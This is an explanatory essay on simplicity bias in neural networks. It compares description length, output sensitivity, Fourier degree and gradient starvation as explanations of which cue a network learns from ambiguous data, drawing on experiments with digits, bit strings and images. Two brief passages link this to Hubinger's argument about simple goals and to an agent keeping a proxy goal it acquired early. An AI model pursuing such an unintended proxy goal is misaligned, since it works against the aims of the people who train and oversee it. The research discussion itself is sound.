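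The basin sizes fit description length less well. Scimeca and colleagues argue that cues with short descriptions correspond to more of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find them. In support, they traced a curve of weight settings from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, along which the training loss stayed near zero. The networks on the curve used colour until close to the orientation end. By this argument, scale should have a larger basin than shape, but it had a smaller one. They say only that the basins "largely" follow the preferences. Basin size also depends on training as well as on how many weight settings use each cue, because it measures where gradient descent ends up from a given start.

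A parameter count is a very loose upper limit on program length. Each of these images shows a single coloured object on a black background, so a program can find one bright pixel and read its colour in a few lines, but the smallest network needed 1,200 parameters, or 38,400 bits at the usual 32 bits each. The figure for orientation is even harder to interpret because none of the networks tried could fit the orientation labels. Even if a narrow network has weights that solve the task, training may not find them, so the counts measure what a ResNet-20 of a given width can *learn*. The researchers report no parameter counts for the photographs of faces, where networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, so the explanation remains untested there.

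### Predicting when a network changes cue

Marty and colleagues make the most precise test, because they predict how much training data a network needs before it abandons one cue for another. In their two-part code, if a model costs *L* bits to describe and *h* bits on average to encode each label, the expected total for *N* examples is

$$L+Nh$$

Plotted against *N*, this is a straight line that starts at *L* and rises by *h* per example. A simple but unreliable cue has a low start and a steep slope, while a complex, reliable one has a high start and a shallow slope. The complex cue gives the shorter total once

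$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}}-h_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex cue takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description after 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 examples. A cue that is right 87% of the time saves about 0.05 bits per example over one that is right 85% of the time. Doubling the saving halves the number of examples needed.

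#### Digits, colours and watermarks

The test data are coloured handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether the digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In one, images labelled "at least 5" are red and the others are green, while in the other the colours are reversed. Colour alone therefore helps only if one environment is more common. Each image also carries a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in its last column, drawn at random from its environment's set of patterns. A network that memorises the patterns can identify the environment and combine it with the colour to determine the label.

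In one scenario there is no useful watermark, a quarter of the images come from the rarer environment, and the digit always gives the right label. Colour is right 75% of the time, so correcting its predictions takes 0.81 bits per label, while a perfect digit reader needs no corrections. The theory predicts that networks use colour when data are scarce and the digit when they are plentiful. If the rule for reading the digit took 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule for colour, networks would switch to the digit at about 2,500 examples.

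In another scenario the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The researchers also flip 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so the digit is right only 85% of the time, and encoding each label from it takes 0.61 bits. The watermark and the colour together always give the right label, but the network has to memorise 50 patterns per environment to use them. The theory predicts that a network relies on the digit at first and drops it once there is enough data for the bits saved on labels to exceed the bits needed to describe the watermarks. More training data then makes the network less robust if the digit is the cue that will still work elsewhere.

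#### Estimating the cost of each cue

To estimate *L*, Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which they have shuffled every cue except one. They compute a prequential code for the labels and count only the bits in excess of what the final network would need:

$$L\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

where *p*ᵢ is the network available when label *i* arrives and *p*_N is the final one. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the networks need 1 bit per label for the first 500 examples and 0.1 bits after that, *L* is 500 × 0.9 = 450 bits. If they take 5,000 examples to make the same improvement, *L* is 4,500 bits.

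Retraining after every example would take too long, so the researchers retrain from scratch at dataset sizes that grow exponentially. They also treat the partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough digit reader takes fewer bits to describe than a good one but needs more bits to encode each label. The theory's prediction at each dataset size is the candidate with the fewest total bits. The researchers estimate *h* from each candidate's loss on the original, unshuffled test data.

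#### Predicted and observed switching points

They then trained new networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original data. To measure reliance on a cue, they shuffled it across the test images and recorded how much accuracy dropped. The observed switching point is the dataset size at which this drop becomes larger for one cue than for the other.

In both scenarios the switch came where the theory predicted. The researchers then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermark patterns. Making colour less reliable made the switch to the digit happen earlier, and adding patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. Across all these settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

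The predicted and observed values were close to equal as well as highly correlated. This is stronger evidence than a high correlation alone, since any theory that predicts the right direction for each change would produce some correlation, and near-equality is much harder to achieve by luck. The predictor is also more independent of the outcome than Kharitonov and Chaabouni's, because none of the networks used to estimate *L* was exposed to competing cues.

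The theory was less accurate about how networks switch cues. It predicts that a network drops one cue completely when it takes up the next, but the trained networks shifted gradually and used both cues around the switching point. Each candidate the theory considers uses a separate set of cues, so the theory leaves out networks that combine cues, such as rough digit recognition with colour.

The watermark scenario also mixes description length with nonlinearity. The meaning of the colours reverses between environments, so the label is the XOR of the colour and the environment. A network that uses this cue must memorise 100 patterns and also compute an XOR, so a preference for linear cues would also favour the digit if the digit is closer to linear. Varying the number of patterns is a better test, because it changes the amount to memorise while the XOR stays the same.

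### Description length or ease of learning

The parameter counts and the prequential codes both come from training the same kind of network whose behaviour they are meant to explain. A cue that is hard to learn by gradient descent will need a wider ResNet-20 and more examples, whatever the length of its program. Both results could therefore reflect ease of learning rather than description length. Marty and colleagues describe a simple model as one that can be learned from few examples. On this view, they have shown that a network with little data and a choice of cues uses the one it can also learn from little data when that cue is the only one available.

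That would still be a finding, because how networks learn each cue separately need not determine what they do when both are present. Learning one cue could help or hinder learning the other. Adding the two lengths also gives a numerical prediction for the switching point, which the claim that networks learn easy cues first does not.

The best reply to this objection is that description length relative to a learner is the right quantity, because every description length is relative to some machine that decodes the description. For Kolmogorov complexity the machine is a programming language, and for a prequential code it is the network together with its training procedure. Someone with the network, the training procedure and the images could reconstruct every label from the code, so the code is a true description of the labels. Marty and colleagues expect pre-training to reduce the description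 length of complex cues, so that networks switch to them on smaller datasets, but they tested only networks that started from random weights.

Program length and prequential code length should differ most clearly for parity. Parity has a short program, but if a network stays at chance for its first 2,000 examples, the prequential code is at least about 2,000 bits long. An arbitrary threshold function has a longer program, but a network may well learn it from far fewer examples.

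The slab data give a rough test of program length itself. When Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate useless in 10% of examples, any of the 49 7-slabs still predicted every label, so using a slab would have saved 0.1 bits per example. Counting the extra cut-offs, as for the 5-slabs, makes a 7-slab's program only about 11 bits longer than the linear rule's. A learner that minimised program length plus the bits needed to encode the labels would switch to a slab after about 110 examples, a tiny training set for data with 50 coordinates, but the networks never switched. A prequential code could account for this if networks need very many examples to learn a slab on its own, but nobody has reported how many they need.

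Program length may also fail to predict which cue networks adopt first in the watermark scenario. A program can store one environment's 50 patterns in 1,600 bits, check whether an image's last column is among them, and combine the answer with the colour. Nobody knows the shortest program that reads handwritten digits well, but 1,600 bits is only enough for 50 numbers at 32-bit precision. If every good digit reader is longer than the watermark program, the watermark is both the simpler and the more reliable cue. A learner that favours short programs would then have no reason to use a good digit reader at any dataset size, but the networks relied on the digit first.

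Both cases support a description length that depends on the learner, but such a length, like Lovering and colleagues' score, overlaps heavily with learning speed. Length and speed are not identical, because Marty and colleagues train each network until it stops improving, however many steps that takes. A cue that needs few examples but many training steps would have a short code and still be learned late in a single training run. None of these experiments includes such a cue.

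The change of definition also matters for Hubinger's argument about goals. If the relevant length depends on the learner, the number of words needed to state a goal is not a good estimate of it, so acquiring gold coins may not be a simple goal even though it takes few words to state. Marty and colleagues could measure this length for a digit or a colour because they could train networks on data in which only that cue predicted the label. Nobody has a comparable training set for a long-term goal.

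## Sensitivity of the output to input changes

Parity can be computed by a one-line program but has the highest possible sensitivity, so networks should learn it easily if they favour short programs and with difficulty if they favour low sensitivity. In practice, the result depends on the architecture. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. The LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while the transformers had difficulty learning it. When the label depended on the parity of only four of the bits, the transformers learned it, but the LSTMs memorised the training set and scored near chance on new strings.

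LSTMs learned a function of sensitivity 40 but failed to learn one of sensitivity 4, so they cannot have a bias toward low sensitivity. The evidence for such a bias concerns transformers.

### Networks with random weights

On average, a function of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 10. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs and estimated the sensitivity of the resulting functions. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero, while LSTMs had a clearly higher sensitivity, though still below 10. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the gap shrank.

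LSTMs and transformers differed more sharply in a search for parity itself. Parity is one of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, functions of five bits, so a function drawn at random is almost never parity. Among ten million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed it, while none of ten million transformers did. Parity may be so common among LSTMs because an LSTM can compute it by keeping a single bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. So a function can have a one-line program and still be rare in some architectures.

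### Fitting random labels

Trained networks may behave differently from networks with random weights, so Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. This training set is extremely ambiguous, because no rule generated the labels and a vast number of functions fit them. Two random strings of 40 bits almost never differ in just one place, so the data also don't show whether flipping one bit should change the label. Both kinds of network started with low sensitivity and became more sensitive during training. By the time they fitted every label, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

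The transformers did not simply choose the least sensitive function that fits the training data. A lookup table that outputs 1 on the training strings labelled 1, and 0 on every other string, fits perfectly and has a sensitivity of almost zero, because the memorised strings are a tiny fraction of the 2^40 possible ones. The transformers trained on the parity of four bits could have fitted their data with such a table, but they learned the parity, which has a sensitivity of 4. Average sensitivity alone would predict that a transformer memorises whenever its training set is sparse. Description length handles this case better, since the table takes about one bit per training example to describe, while specifying four of the 40 input positions takes 17 bits. Sensitivity may still be useful for ranking the rules that a transformer can learn, but something else must explain why it does not learn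 the table.

Bhattamishra and colleagues are similarly cautious. They say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain why transformers do well on sparse parities.

### Why one bit has little effect on a transformer

*Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the bias to the way transformers combine their inputs. An attention layer takes a weighted average over all positions in the string. If the weights are spread out, one bit among *N* contributes about 1/*N* of the average, so flipping it changes little. The network can amplify the change through layer normalisation, which divides each internal vector by the spread of its coordinates and so magnifies small differences when that spread is tiny.

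Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, adapt this argument. For a network that gives its answer at an end marker after the string, their bound on the effect of one flip is

$$\text{change in final activation}\le \frac{C}{N}\,\beta(x)\,\beta(x')$$

Here *x*′ is *x* with one bit flipped, and *C* depends on the architecture and the allowed range of weights. The factor β(*x*) measures how much the normalisation steps together can amplify a difference. If the answer must change by a fixed margin when a bit flips, the product of the two β factors must grow in proportion to *N*. That requires internal vectors with almost equal coordinates, and a small random change to the weights usually makes them less equal. Weights that compute a very sensitive function on long strings therefore occupy a tiny part of the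 space of possible weights.

Kövér and colleagues make the argument more precise by looking at individual strings instead of the average. A string has zero sensitivity if no single flip changes the output. They prove that, for a transformer with *L* layers and internal vectors of *D* coordinates, random weights almost surely give at least

$$N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$$

strings of zero sensitivity once *N* is large enough. A function with fewer such strings takes up no volume at all in the space of weights. Parity has none, because every flip changes its output. Majority has an enormous number, since one flip matters only when the count of ones is close to half.

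#### The first bit

FIRST, the function that copies the first bit of the string, has an average sensitivity of 1, the lowest of any balanced function. Yet no string has zero sensitivity, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore implies that FIRST, like parity, is unlearnable on long enough strings. But when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings, every network learned FIRST perfectly. Every network also learned majority, and none learned parity.

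There is no contradiction, because the theorem holds only in the limit of long strings, and a length of 100 can be very far from that limit. With two layers and 512 coordinates, the formula gives about 10^245 strings of zero sensitivity at *N* = 100, but only about 10^30 strings exist. With six layers and 16 coordinates, which the random sampling of networks could also produce, the formula guarantees less than one string at any length.

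The limit can be so remote because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. If an attention head scores the first position 10 points above all the others, that position gets 99.5% of the weight when there are 100 others and about 2% when there are a million. A network with bounded scores must eventually lose the first bit as the input grows, but not at any length in these experiments.

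The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation, whereas practical networks add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, a transformer cannot compute *any* non-constant function, including majority, with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long strings. The limit therefore gives no basis for ranking one cue above another in the version closest to real networks.

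FIRST and majority would make a useful cue pair because two sensitivity measures predict that a network will adopt different cues. On 100 bits, average sensitivity predicts FIRST, which has the lower value (1, against about 8 for majority). The number of zero-sensitivity strings predicts majority, which has more of them. Transformers can learn both functions at that length, so a test that put them in conflict would measure preference rather than ability. Kövér and colleagues trained on each function separately, so their experiments don't settle which one transformers prefer.

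### A target function and a less sensitive rival

Peters and colleagues made functions of different sensitivity compete by adding noise to the inputs. They labeled each string with a target function and then flipped each of its bits with a fixed probability, so the network was trained on corrupted strings with the labels of the originals. The aim was for the network to learn the target function well enough to label clean strings.

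Noise does not always favour a simpler function. For parity, and for majority of an odd number of bits, the best prediction from a corrupted string is the function's own value on that string. Transformers trained on corrupted strings learned majorities of three and five bits, and some runs learned the parity of four bits among 20. The parity result shows that transformers can learn a fairly sensitive rule, even from noisy data, when every less sensitive rule fits worse.

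For most functions, the best predictor on noisy strings is less sensitive than the target. Peters and colleagues prove this on average for random functions of many bits. At a flip rate of 20%, the best predictor's average sensitivity is about 34% of the number of bits by their formula, compared with 50% for the target. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few bits each. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but their accuracy on clean strings fell as the sensitivity gap between the target and the best predictor grew. Peters and colleagues note that the accuracy gap also grows with the sensitivity gap, so the networks may have adopted the best predictor because of its higher accuracy rather than its lower sensitivity.

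#### The trap

To separate the two, Peters and colleagues searched for a target whose rival is much less sensitive but almost as accurate. They chose a function that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are 1. The input also contains six irrelevant bits, and the flip rate is 20%.

Flips tend to move the number of ones towards four. A corrupted string with exactly two ones is therefore slightly more likely than not (51.8%) to have started with three or four, so the best predictor outputs 1 for it. The two functions differ only on these strings. The figures below follow from the functions' definitions and the flip rate.

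| | Target | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones that gives output 1 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Fourier degree | 8 | 8 |

The rival is less sensitive because its lower cut-off is between one and two ones instead of between two and three. Few strings have one or two ones, so fewer bit flips cross that cut-off.

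Peters and colleagues trained each kind of network 19 times on 10,000 noisy strings. The transformers moved towards the rival function, although a few runs ended noticeably closer to the target. The LSTMs instead failed by memorising the training strings. They did no better than a lookup table of the noisy data, so their failure doesn't show which of the two functions they would tend to learn.

The researchers then added a term to the transformers' loss,

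$$-\lambda\, s(\hat f)$$

where *s* is the average sensitivity of the network's function and λ sets the strength of the term. Training minimises the loss, so this term rewards sensitivity. (The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, which is the reverse.) With λ = 1, transformers escaped the trap and learned the target. Only a narrow range of λ worked.

#### How much the trap isolates

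This pair is better matched than its designers claim. Both functions depend only on the number of ones, and both need two linear cuts, one at each end of a range. Their programs differ only in one cut-off, so they are almost the same length. A preference for the rival is therefore hard to explain by linearity or program length. Nobody measured how quickly a transformer learns each function on its own, or how easily a probe could read each from an untrained network, so either factor could still explain the preference.

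Accuracy is still a confound, though a weaker one than in the experiment with random functions. The rival predicts noisy labels slightly better than the target does, and Peters and colleagues kept each network at the epoch where it scored best on noisy validation data, which also favours the rival. The advantage is small. About 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings have two ones among the relevant bits, and the rival is expected to match the labels on 39 more of these strings than the target, with a standard deviation of 33. The target would fit better in roughly one random training set in eight. Repeating the experiment on such training sets would give the cleanest test of sensitivity so far.

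The result with the altered loss is the better evidence. It shows that the architecture and optimiser can learn the target from noisy data once something offsets the bias towards the rival. It doesn't prove that low sensitivity caused that bias, because rewarding sensitivity would push a network away from the rival whatever the cause.

In another experiment, the reward failed to overcome a small difference in accuracy. The target was the majority of four bits, with a tie counting as 1, and the flip rate was 32%. The best predictor then outputs 1 unless all four bits are 0, and it is about two percentage points more accurate than the target on noisy strings. Transformers failed to learn the target with or without the reward term.

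### Fourier degree as a rival account

Low-sensitivity functions tend to have most of their Fourier weight on small sets of bits, so a preference for low sensitivity is hard to distinguish from a preference for low degree. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) argue for a preference for low degree in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They conclude that when part of the input space is missing from the training data, transformers and some simpler models tend towards the lowest-degree function that fits the part they did see, though some networks, such as those trained with larger learning rates, keep a little of the higher-degree terms.

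Suppose bits are written as −1 and +1, and *x*₁ is +1 in every training string. The functions *x*₂ (degree 1) and *x*₁*x*₂ (degree 2) then give the same labels throughout training. A minimum-degree learner adopts *x*₂, so it ignores *x*₁ when *x*₁ varies after training. Any ambiguous training set on strings of bits likewise leaves out exactly the strings on which the cues disagree.

Sensitivity gives the same result here, since *x*₂ has sensitivity 1 and *x*₁*x*₂ has sensitivity 2. The two measures agree on every parity, so the parity pairs of Qiu and colleagues cannot distinguish between them.

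Two different rules that join bits with "and" can fit the same training set. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, each 0 or 1. One rule outputs 1 when the first two bits are both 1, and the other outputs 1 only when all three are. The rules disagree only on 110, so a training set without that string is consistent with both.

| Rule | Fourier degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First two bits are 1 | 2 | 1 |
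| All three bits are 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The shorter rule has lower degree, but the longer one has lower sensitivity, because each extra condition makes an output of 1 rarer and leaves fewer strings where flipping a bit changes the output. A rule with ten conditions has degree 10 but a sensitivity of only 0.02. A network that always adopted the rule with the lowest sensitivity would therefore add needless conditions, which seems unlikely, though none of these experiments tests this. Part of the problem is that the labels become more unbalanced as conditions are added, so sensitivity is a fairer measure for comparing cues that give each label equally often.

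Degree also handles the lookup table for sparse data correctly. The table's sensitivity is almost zero, but its degree is usually close to the number of bits, so a minimum-degree learner would choose a parity of four instead.

The trap gives limited support to sensitivity over degree as a predictor of which function a network learns. Both functions have degree 8, but the rival has about nine times as much squared weight on the eight-bit parity (0.108 against 0.012). A learner that breaks ties in degree by minimising the weight on the highest-degree term should therefore learn the target, but the transformers learned the rival. However, the trap differs from the setting that Abbe and colleagues describe, because its training strings cover the whole input space and the rival fits the noisy labels slightly better. A fair comparison needs an ambiguous training set with balanced cues, such as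 four-bit parity and 15-bit majority, which degree and sensitivity rank in opposite orders.

### Words and pictures

When inputs are not strings of bits, researchers have to decide what counts as a small change. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity to word replacements on two sentiment datasets of film reviews. Transformers and LSTMs both became more sensitive during training, as they had on bit strings. The transformers had ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs on bit strings, but they did not on either review dataset. The researchers list this among the results that do not support their hypothesis.

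Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable result in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*. They perturb one token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) at a time and report that transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks and than convolutional networks on images. The two papers disagree about text, so the result may depend on the task or the kind of perturbation. Neither tests competing cues, and a network's overall sensitivity does not identify its cue, since two networks could be equally sensitive while one classifies an image by the duck and the other by the water.

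#### Frequencies in images

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object to measuring an image classifier's complexity by total output change, because a simple function with large outputs can change as much as a complex function with small ones. They tested an adapted version of Teney and colleagues' line-based measure on CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. The measure showed no consistent trend when they altered the networks to favour simpler functions.

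Their alternative splits each image into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour across the picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. They morph only one band of one image towards the same band of another, leave the rest alone, and record how much the output changes for the distance moved. The score is

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{sensitivity to low frequencies}}{\text{sensitivity to high frequencies}}$$

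and they read a higher ratio as a stronger simplicity bias. To vary the bias, they used smoother activation functions in two convolutional networks and smaller scaling factors in the layer normalisation of a vision transformer. The table gives the values after fine-tuning at the two ends of each range.

| Network | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
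| ResNet-50 | 3.28 → 3.22 | 2.06 → 1.33 | 1.59 → 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 → 4.03 | 7.45 → 3.00 | 0.57 → 1.34 |
| Vision transformer | 3.11 → 2.55 | 1.18 → 0.77 | 2.64 → 3.31 |

The changes mostly suppressed the response to fine detail. Chang and colleagues call the trend consistent, although the ratio for ResNet-101 fell from 0.64 to 0.58 before rising. They also report that a stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on images unlike those in training but less resistance to adversarial changes to the input.

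The vision transformer has the highest ratio, which agrees with the results on bits. But the ratios of the two ResNets differ by a factor of almost three before any alteration, so the type of architecture explains only part of the variation.

"Frequency" also has a different meaning here than in the theory of Boolean functions. Chang and colleagues' frequency bands describe the image itself, whereas Fourier degree describes how the output depends on combinations of inputs. A rule that adds up the pixels in a fine checkerboard pattern and compares the sum with a cut-off responds only to high spatial frequencies, yet it is linear and can be quite insensitive to any one pixel. That rule would be complex by their ratio but not by average sensitivity. A network with a high ratio probably relies on cues that survive blurring, but this doesn't establish that it tends to learn functions whose output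 rarely changes.

#### Scoring natural cues

Predicting which of two natural cues a network will adopt requires scoring the sensitivity of each cue, and the scores depend on which edits to the input are allowed. Two possible cues in film reviews are the presence of the word "excellent" and a length of more than 100 words. Replacing words one at a time never changes the length, so the length cue has zero sensitivity and the network should always adopt it. If the edits add or remove a word instead, a review of exactly 100 words can change its label, and the word cue may have the lower sensitivity when few reviews contain "excellent". For bits, the natural edit is to flip one at a time, though a frozen layer of running parities can still reverse the ranking. Reviews and photographs have no such natural unit, so an experimenter must choose the edits before training, on grounds other than which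 cue the network turns out to adopt.

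## Learning speed and gradient starvation

Sensitivity and the other measures so far score the function that a network might learn. Gradient starvation instead explains cue choice by the course of training. If a network quickly learns one cue that removes most of its errors, little gradient remains for learning a second cue. This effect does not require any preference for simple functions.

### Two perfect cues, one four times as loud

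Take a linear classifier with two inputs. The label *y* is −1 or +1, the first input is always 4*y* and the second is always *y*, so both cues are right on every example. The output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its sign is the classifier's answer. Multiplying the output by *y* gives *m* = 4*w*₁ + *w*₂, which is the same for every example. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and each training step changes the weights by

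$$\Delta w_1=\eta\,\frac{4}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \Delta w_2=\eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where η is the learning rate. The shared factor 1/(1 + e^*m*) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, it is 0.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 0.2 and 0.05, which brings the factor down to 0.30, and a second step brings it to 0.20. The loud cue causes nearly all of this fall, but the fall shrinks the quiet cue's updates just as much.

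The table continues the example with very small steps. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and a cue's contribution is its share of *m*.

| Time | Loud cue's contribution | Quiet cue's contribution | Quiet cue's contribution if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 4.32 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 7.00 | 0.44 | 4.57 |
| 10,000 | 11.34 | 0.71 | 9.21 |

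At time 6 the classifier is 99% confident on its training examples. If the loud input is set to zero, the quiet cue gives 57% confidence, whereas it would have reached 84% without a competitor. Longer training helps very little, because the contributions grow only with the logarithm of time. The quiet cue would not give 99% confidence by itself until about time 5 × 10³².

On a conflict test, the classifier follows the loud cue at every point in training because that cue contributes 16 times as much to the output as the quiet cue. Its input is four times as large and its weight grows four times as fast. Gradient starvation keeps the quiet cue weak in absolute terms, but it doesn't cause this ratio, which would be the same if the gradient never shrank.

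An extra layer makes the imbalance much worse. Suppose each cue passes through its own hidden unit, which has an input weight and an output weight of equal size. Each contribution then grows in proportion to its current size, and the loud cue's proportional growth rate is four times the quiet cue's. If both contributions start at 0.001, the quiet cue's is only 0.008 when the loud cue's reaches 4.6, which is more than 500 times as large.

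### Loud cues and common cues

The growth equation for that two-layer example comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who also coined the term "gradient starvation". They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer under strong assumptions, including that examples from different classes activate different hidden units. They show that when each class consists of one repeated input, the time needed to reach a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to both the input's size and the class's frequency, so doubling either one roughly halves the time.

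They then let two cues compete within one class. Every example of the class contains the first cue and a fraction *q* also contains the second, while neither cue occurs in the other class. The second cue is therefore completely informative when it is present. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, its confidence on an input with only the second cue is at most

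$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

For a cue present in a tenth of the examples, the limit is 61% when training stops at 99% confidence and 72% when it stops at 99.99%. Both cues are single directions in the input, so neither is more complex. The rarer cue is learned more weakly because fewer examples contribute to its updates and because those examples also contain the common cue.

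Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the network responds weakly to the rare cue. Their conclusion that it cannot classify this cue is too strong, because under their assumptions it still answers correctly with confidence above 50%. The weak response matters when something else in the input favors the other class.

They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It scored 100% on new images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They attribute the failure to frequency, because brightness is present in every image while details such as whiskers are not. But brightness is also a linear function of the pixels, short to describe and easy to decode, so this experiment cannot show which property mattered.

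### A small shift of two crescents

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) show that a tiny change to the data can determine whether a network learns a second cue. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points arranged in two interleaved crescents. When no straight line separated the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture each failed to restore the curved boundary.

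The shift affects whether the simpler boundary leaves any errors, and those errors drive the network to learn the curve. It barely changes how complex either boundary is.

Their theory covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights. For each training example, they compute how the output changes with each weight, multiply by the label, and collect the results in a matrix. They call the directions in this matrix's singular value decomposition features, and each has a strength *s*. Let *z*ⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

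$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Gradient starvation occurs when making feature *i* stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature *j*. This provably happens when the two features are slightly coupled and *i* is the stronger one. Because the result concerns the end point of training with weight decay, stopping training too early cannot explain it.

These features do not always correspond to individual cues. In the worked example above, every row of the matrix is (4, 1), so the two cues form a single feature and the definition does not apply to competition between them. It applies only when the cues vary separately to some extent, for instance when each is faint in some examples.

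#### Penalising confidence

The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

$$\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. A network can reduce its loss on a difficult example by relying more on a cue it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old cue also raises the output on examples that the network already classifies confidently, which the penalty makes costly. With this penalty the network learned the curved boundary on the shifted crescents.

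It also changed the results on images:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 with adversarial changes | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits with the colours reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

Both networks trained on the coloured digits scored 9.4% on blank images with only the reversed colour, so both had learned colour. The penalty made one network learn shape as well, and shape outweighed colour when the digit was present. That network was also much less confident on the blank images.

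However, the digit results are weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure. In training, colour gave the right label about 85% of the time and the digit at most 75%, so even an unbiased learner would favour colour. The researchers also tuned the settings using the reversed test images. For the portraits, they chose four settings, two per class, to maximise accuracy on the worst group (blond men). This could have raised that accuracy partly by making the network answer "blond" more often.

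The penalty would not help in the worked example either. It multiplies both weight updates by the same factor, so the loud cue would still contribute 16 times as much as the other cue.

### Whether the second cue comes late or never

Gradient starvation can support the weaker claim that networks learn the easier cue first and the stronger claim that they never learn the harder one. An argument that an agent will keep a proxy goal it acquired early requires something like the stronger claim.

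Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, provide evidence for the first. They measure how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain. Let *F* be the network's answer, *L* the linear classifier's answer and *Y* the label. The mutual information *I*(*F*; *Y*) is the number of bits that *F* reveals about *Y*, and *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*) is the number it adds for someone who already knows *L*. The explained share is

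$$\frac{I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L)}{I(F;Y)}$$

On a task that divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, a linear classifier explained 0.80 of the network's performance when the network first performed as well as the classifier. A random classifier with the same accuracy would explain only 0.31. The network later learned nonlinear rules but kept the linear one, even after it had fitted every training label. Small convolutional networks similarly explained the early performance of an 18-layer one, but the phases were less clearly separated.

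The network went on to learn more than a linear rule because no linear rule fits that task well. An ambiguous training set removes this pressure to learn more, since the first cue the network learns is enough for every example.

#### What a few exceptions do

Suppose that in the worked example the loud cue is wrong 10% of the time and the quiet cue is still always right. The loud cue's contribution soon rises to about log 9, or 2.2, where any further increase would raise the loss on the exceptions by as much as it lowered the loss elsewhere. The classifier then gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 on 90% of the examples and 0.9 on the rest, an average of 0.18. The quiet cue therefore learns at 0.18/0.5 = 36% of its original speed. This is fast enough for it to overtake the loud cue at about time 10, after which the classifier gets every example right.

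Qiu and colleagues derive the general form of this slowdown. If the easy cue agrees with the label with probability λ and the network already makes the best use of it, the gradient for the harder cue falls to a fraction

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

of what it would be without the easy cue. That is 36% at λ = 0.9, 4% at 0.99 and zero at 1. The formula shows how the two claims come apart: below 1 the second cue is delayed, and at 1 it has no errors left to learn from.

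Their experiments, which trained a two-layer network on fresh examples at every step, were consistent with this account. An easy cue delayed learning of the harder one, and the delay grew sharply once λ passed a threshold. Even an easy cue almost as complex as the harder one caused a delay. But even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the harder cue perfectly. They usually also kept the easy cue, in a separate group of units, although at λ of about 0.6 it faded as they came to rely on the harder one.

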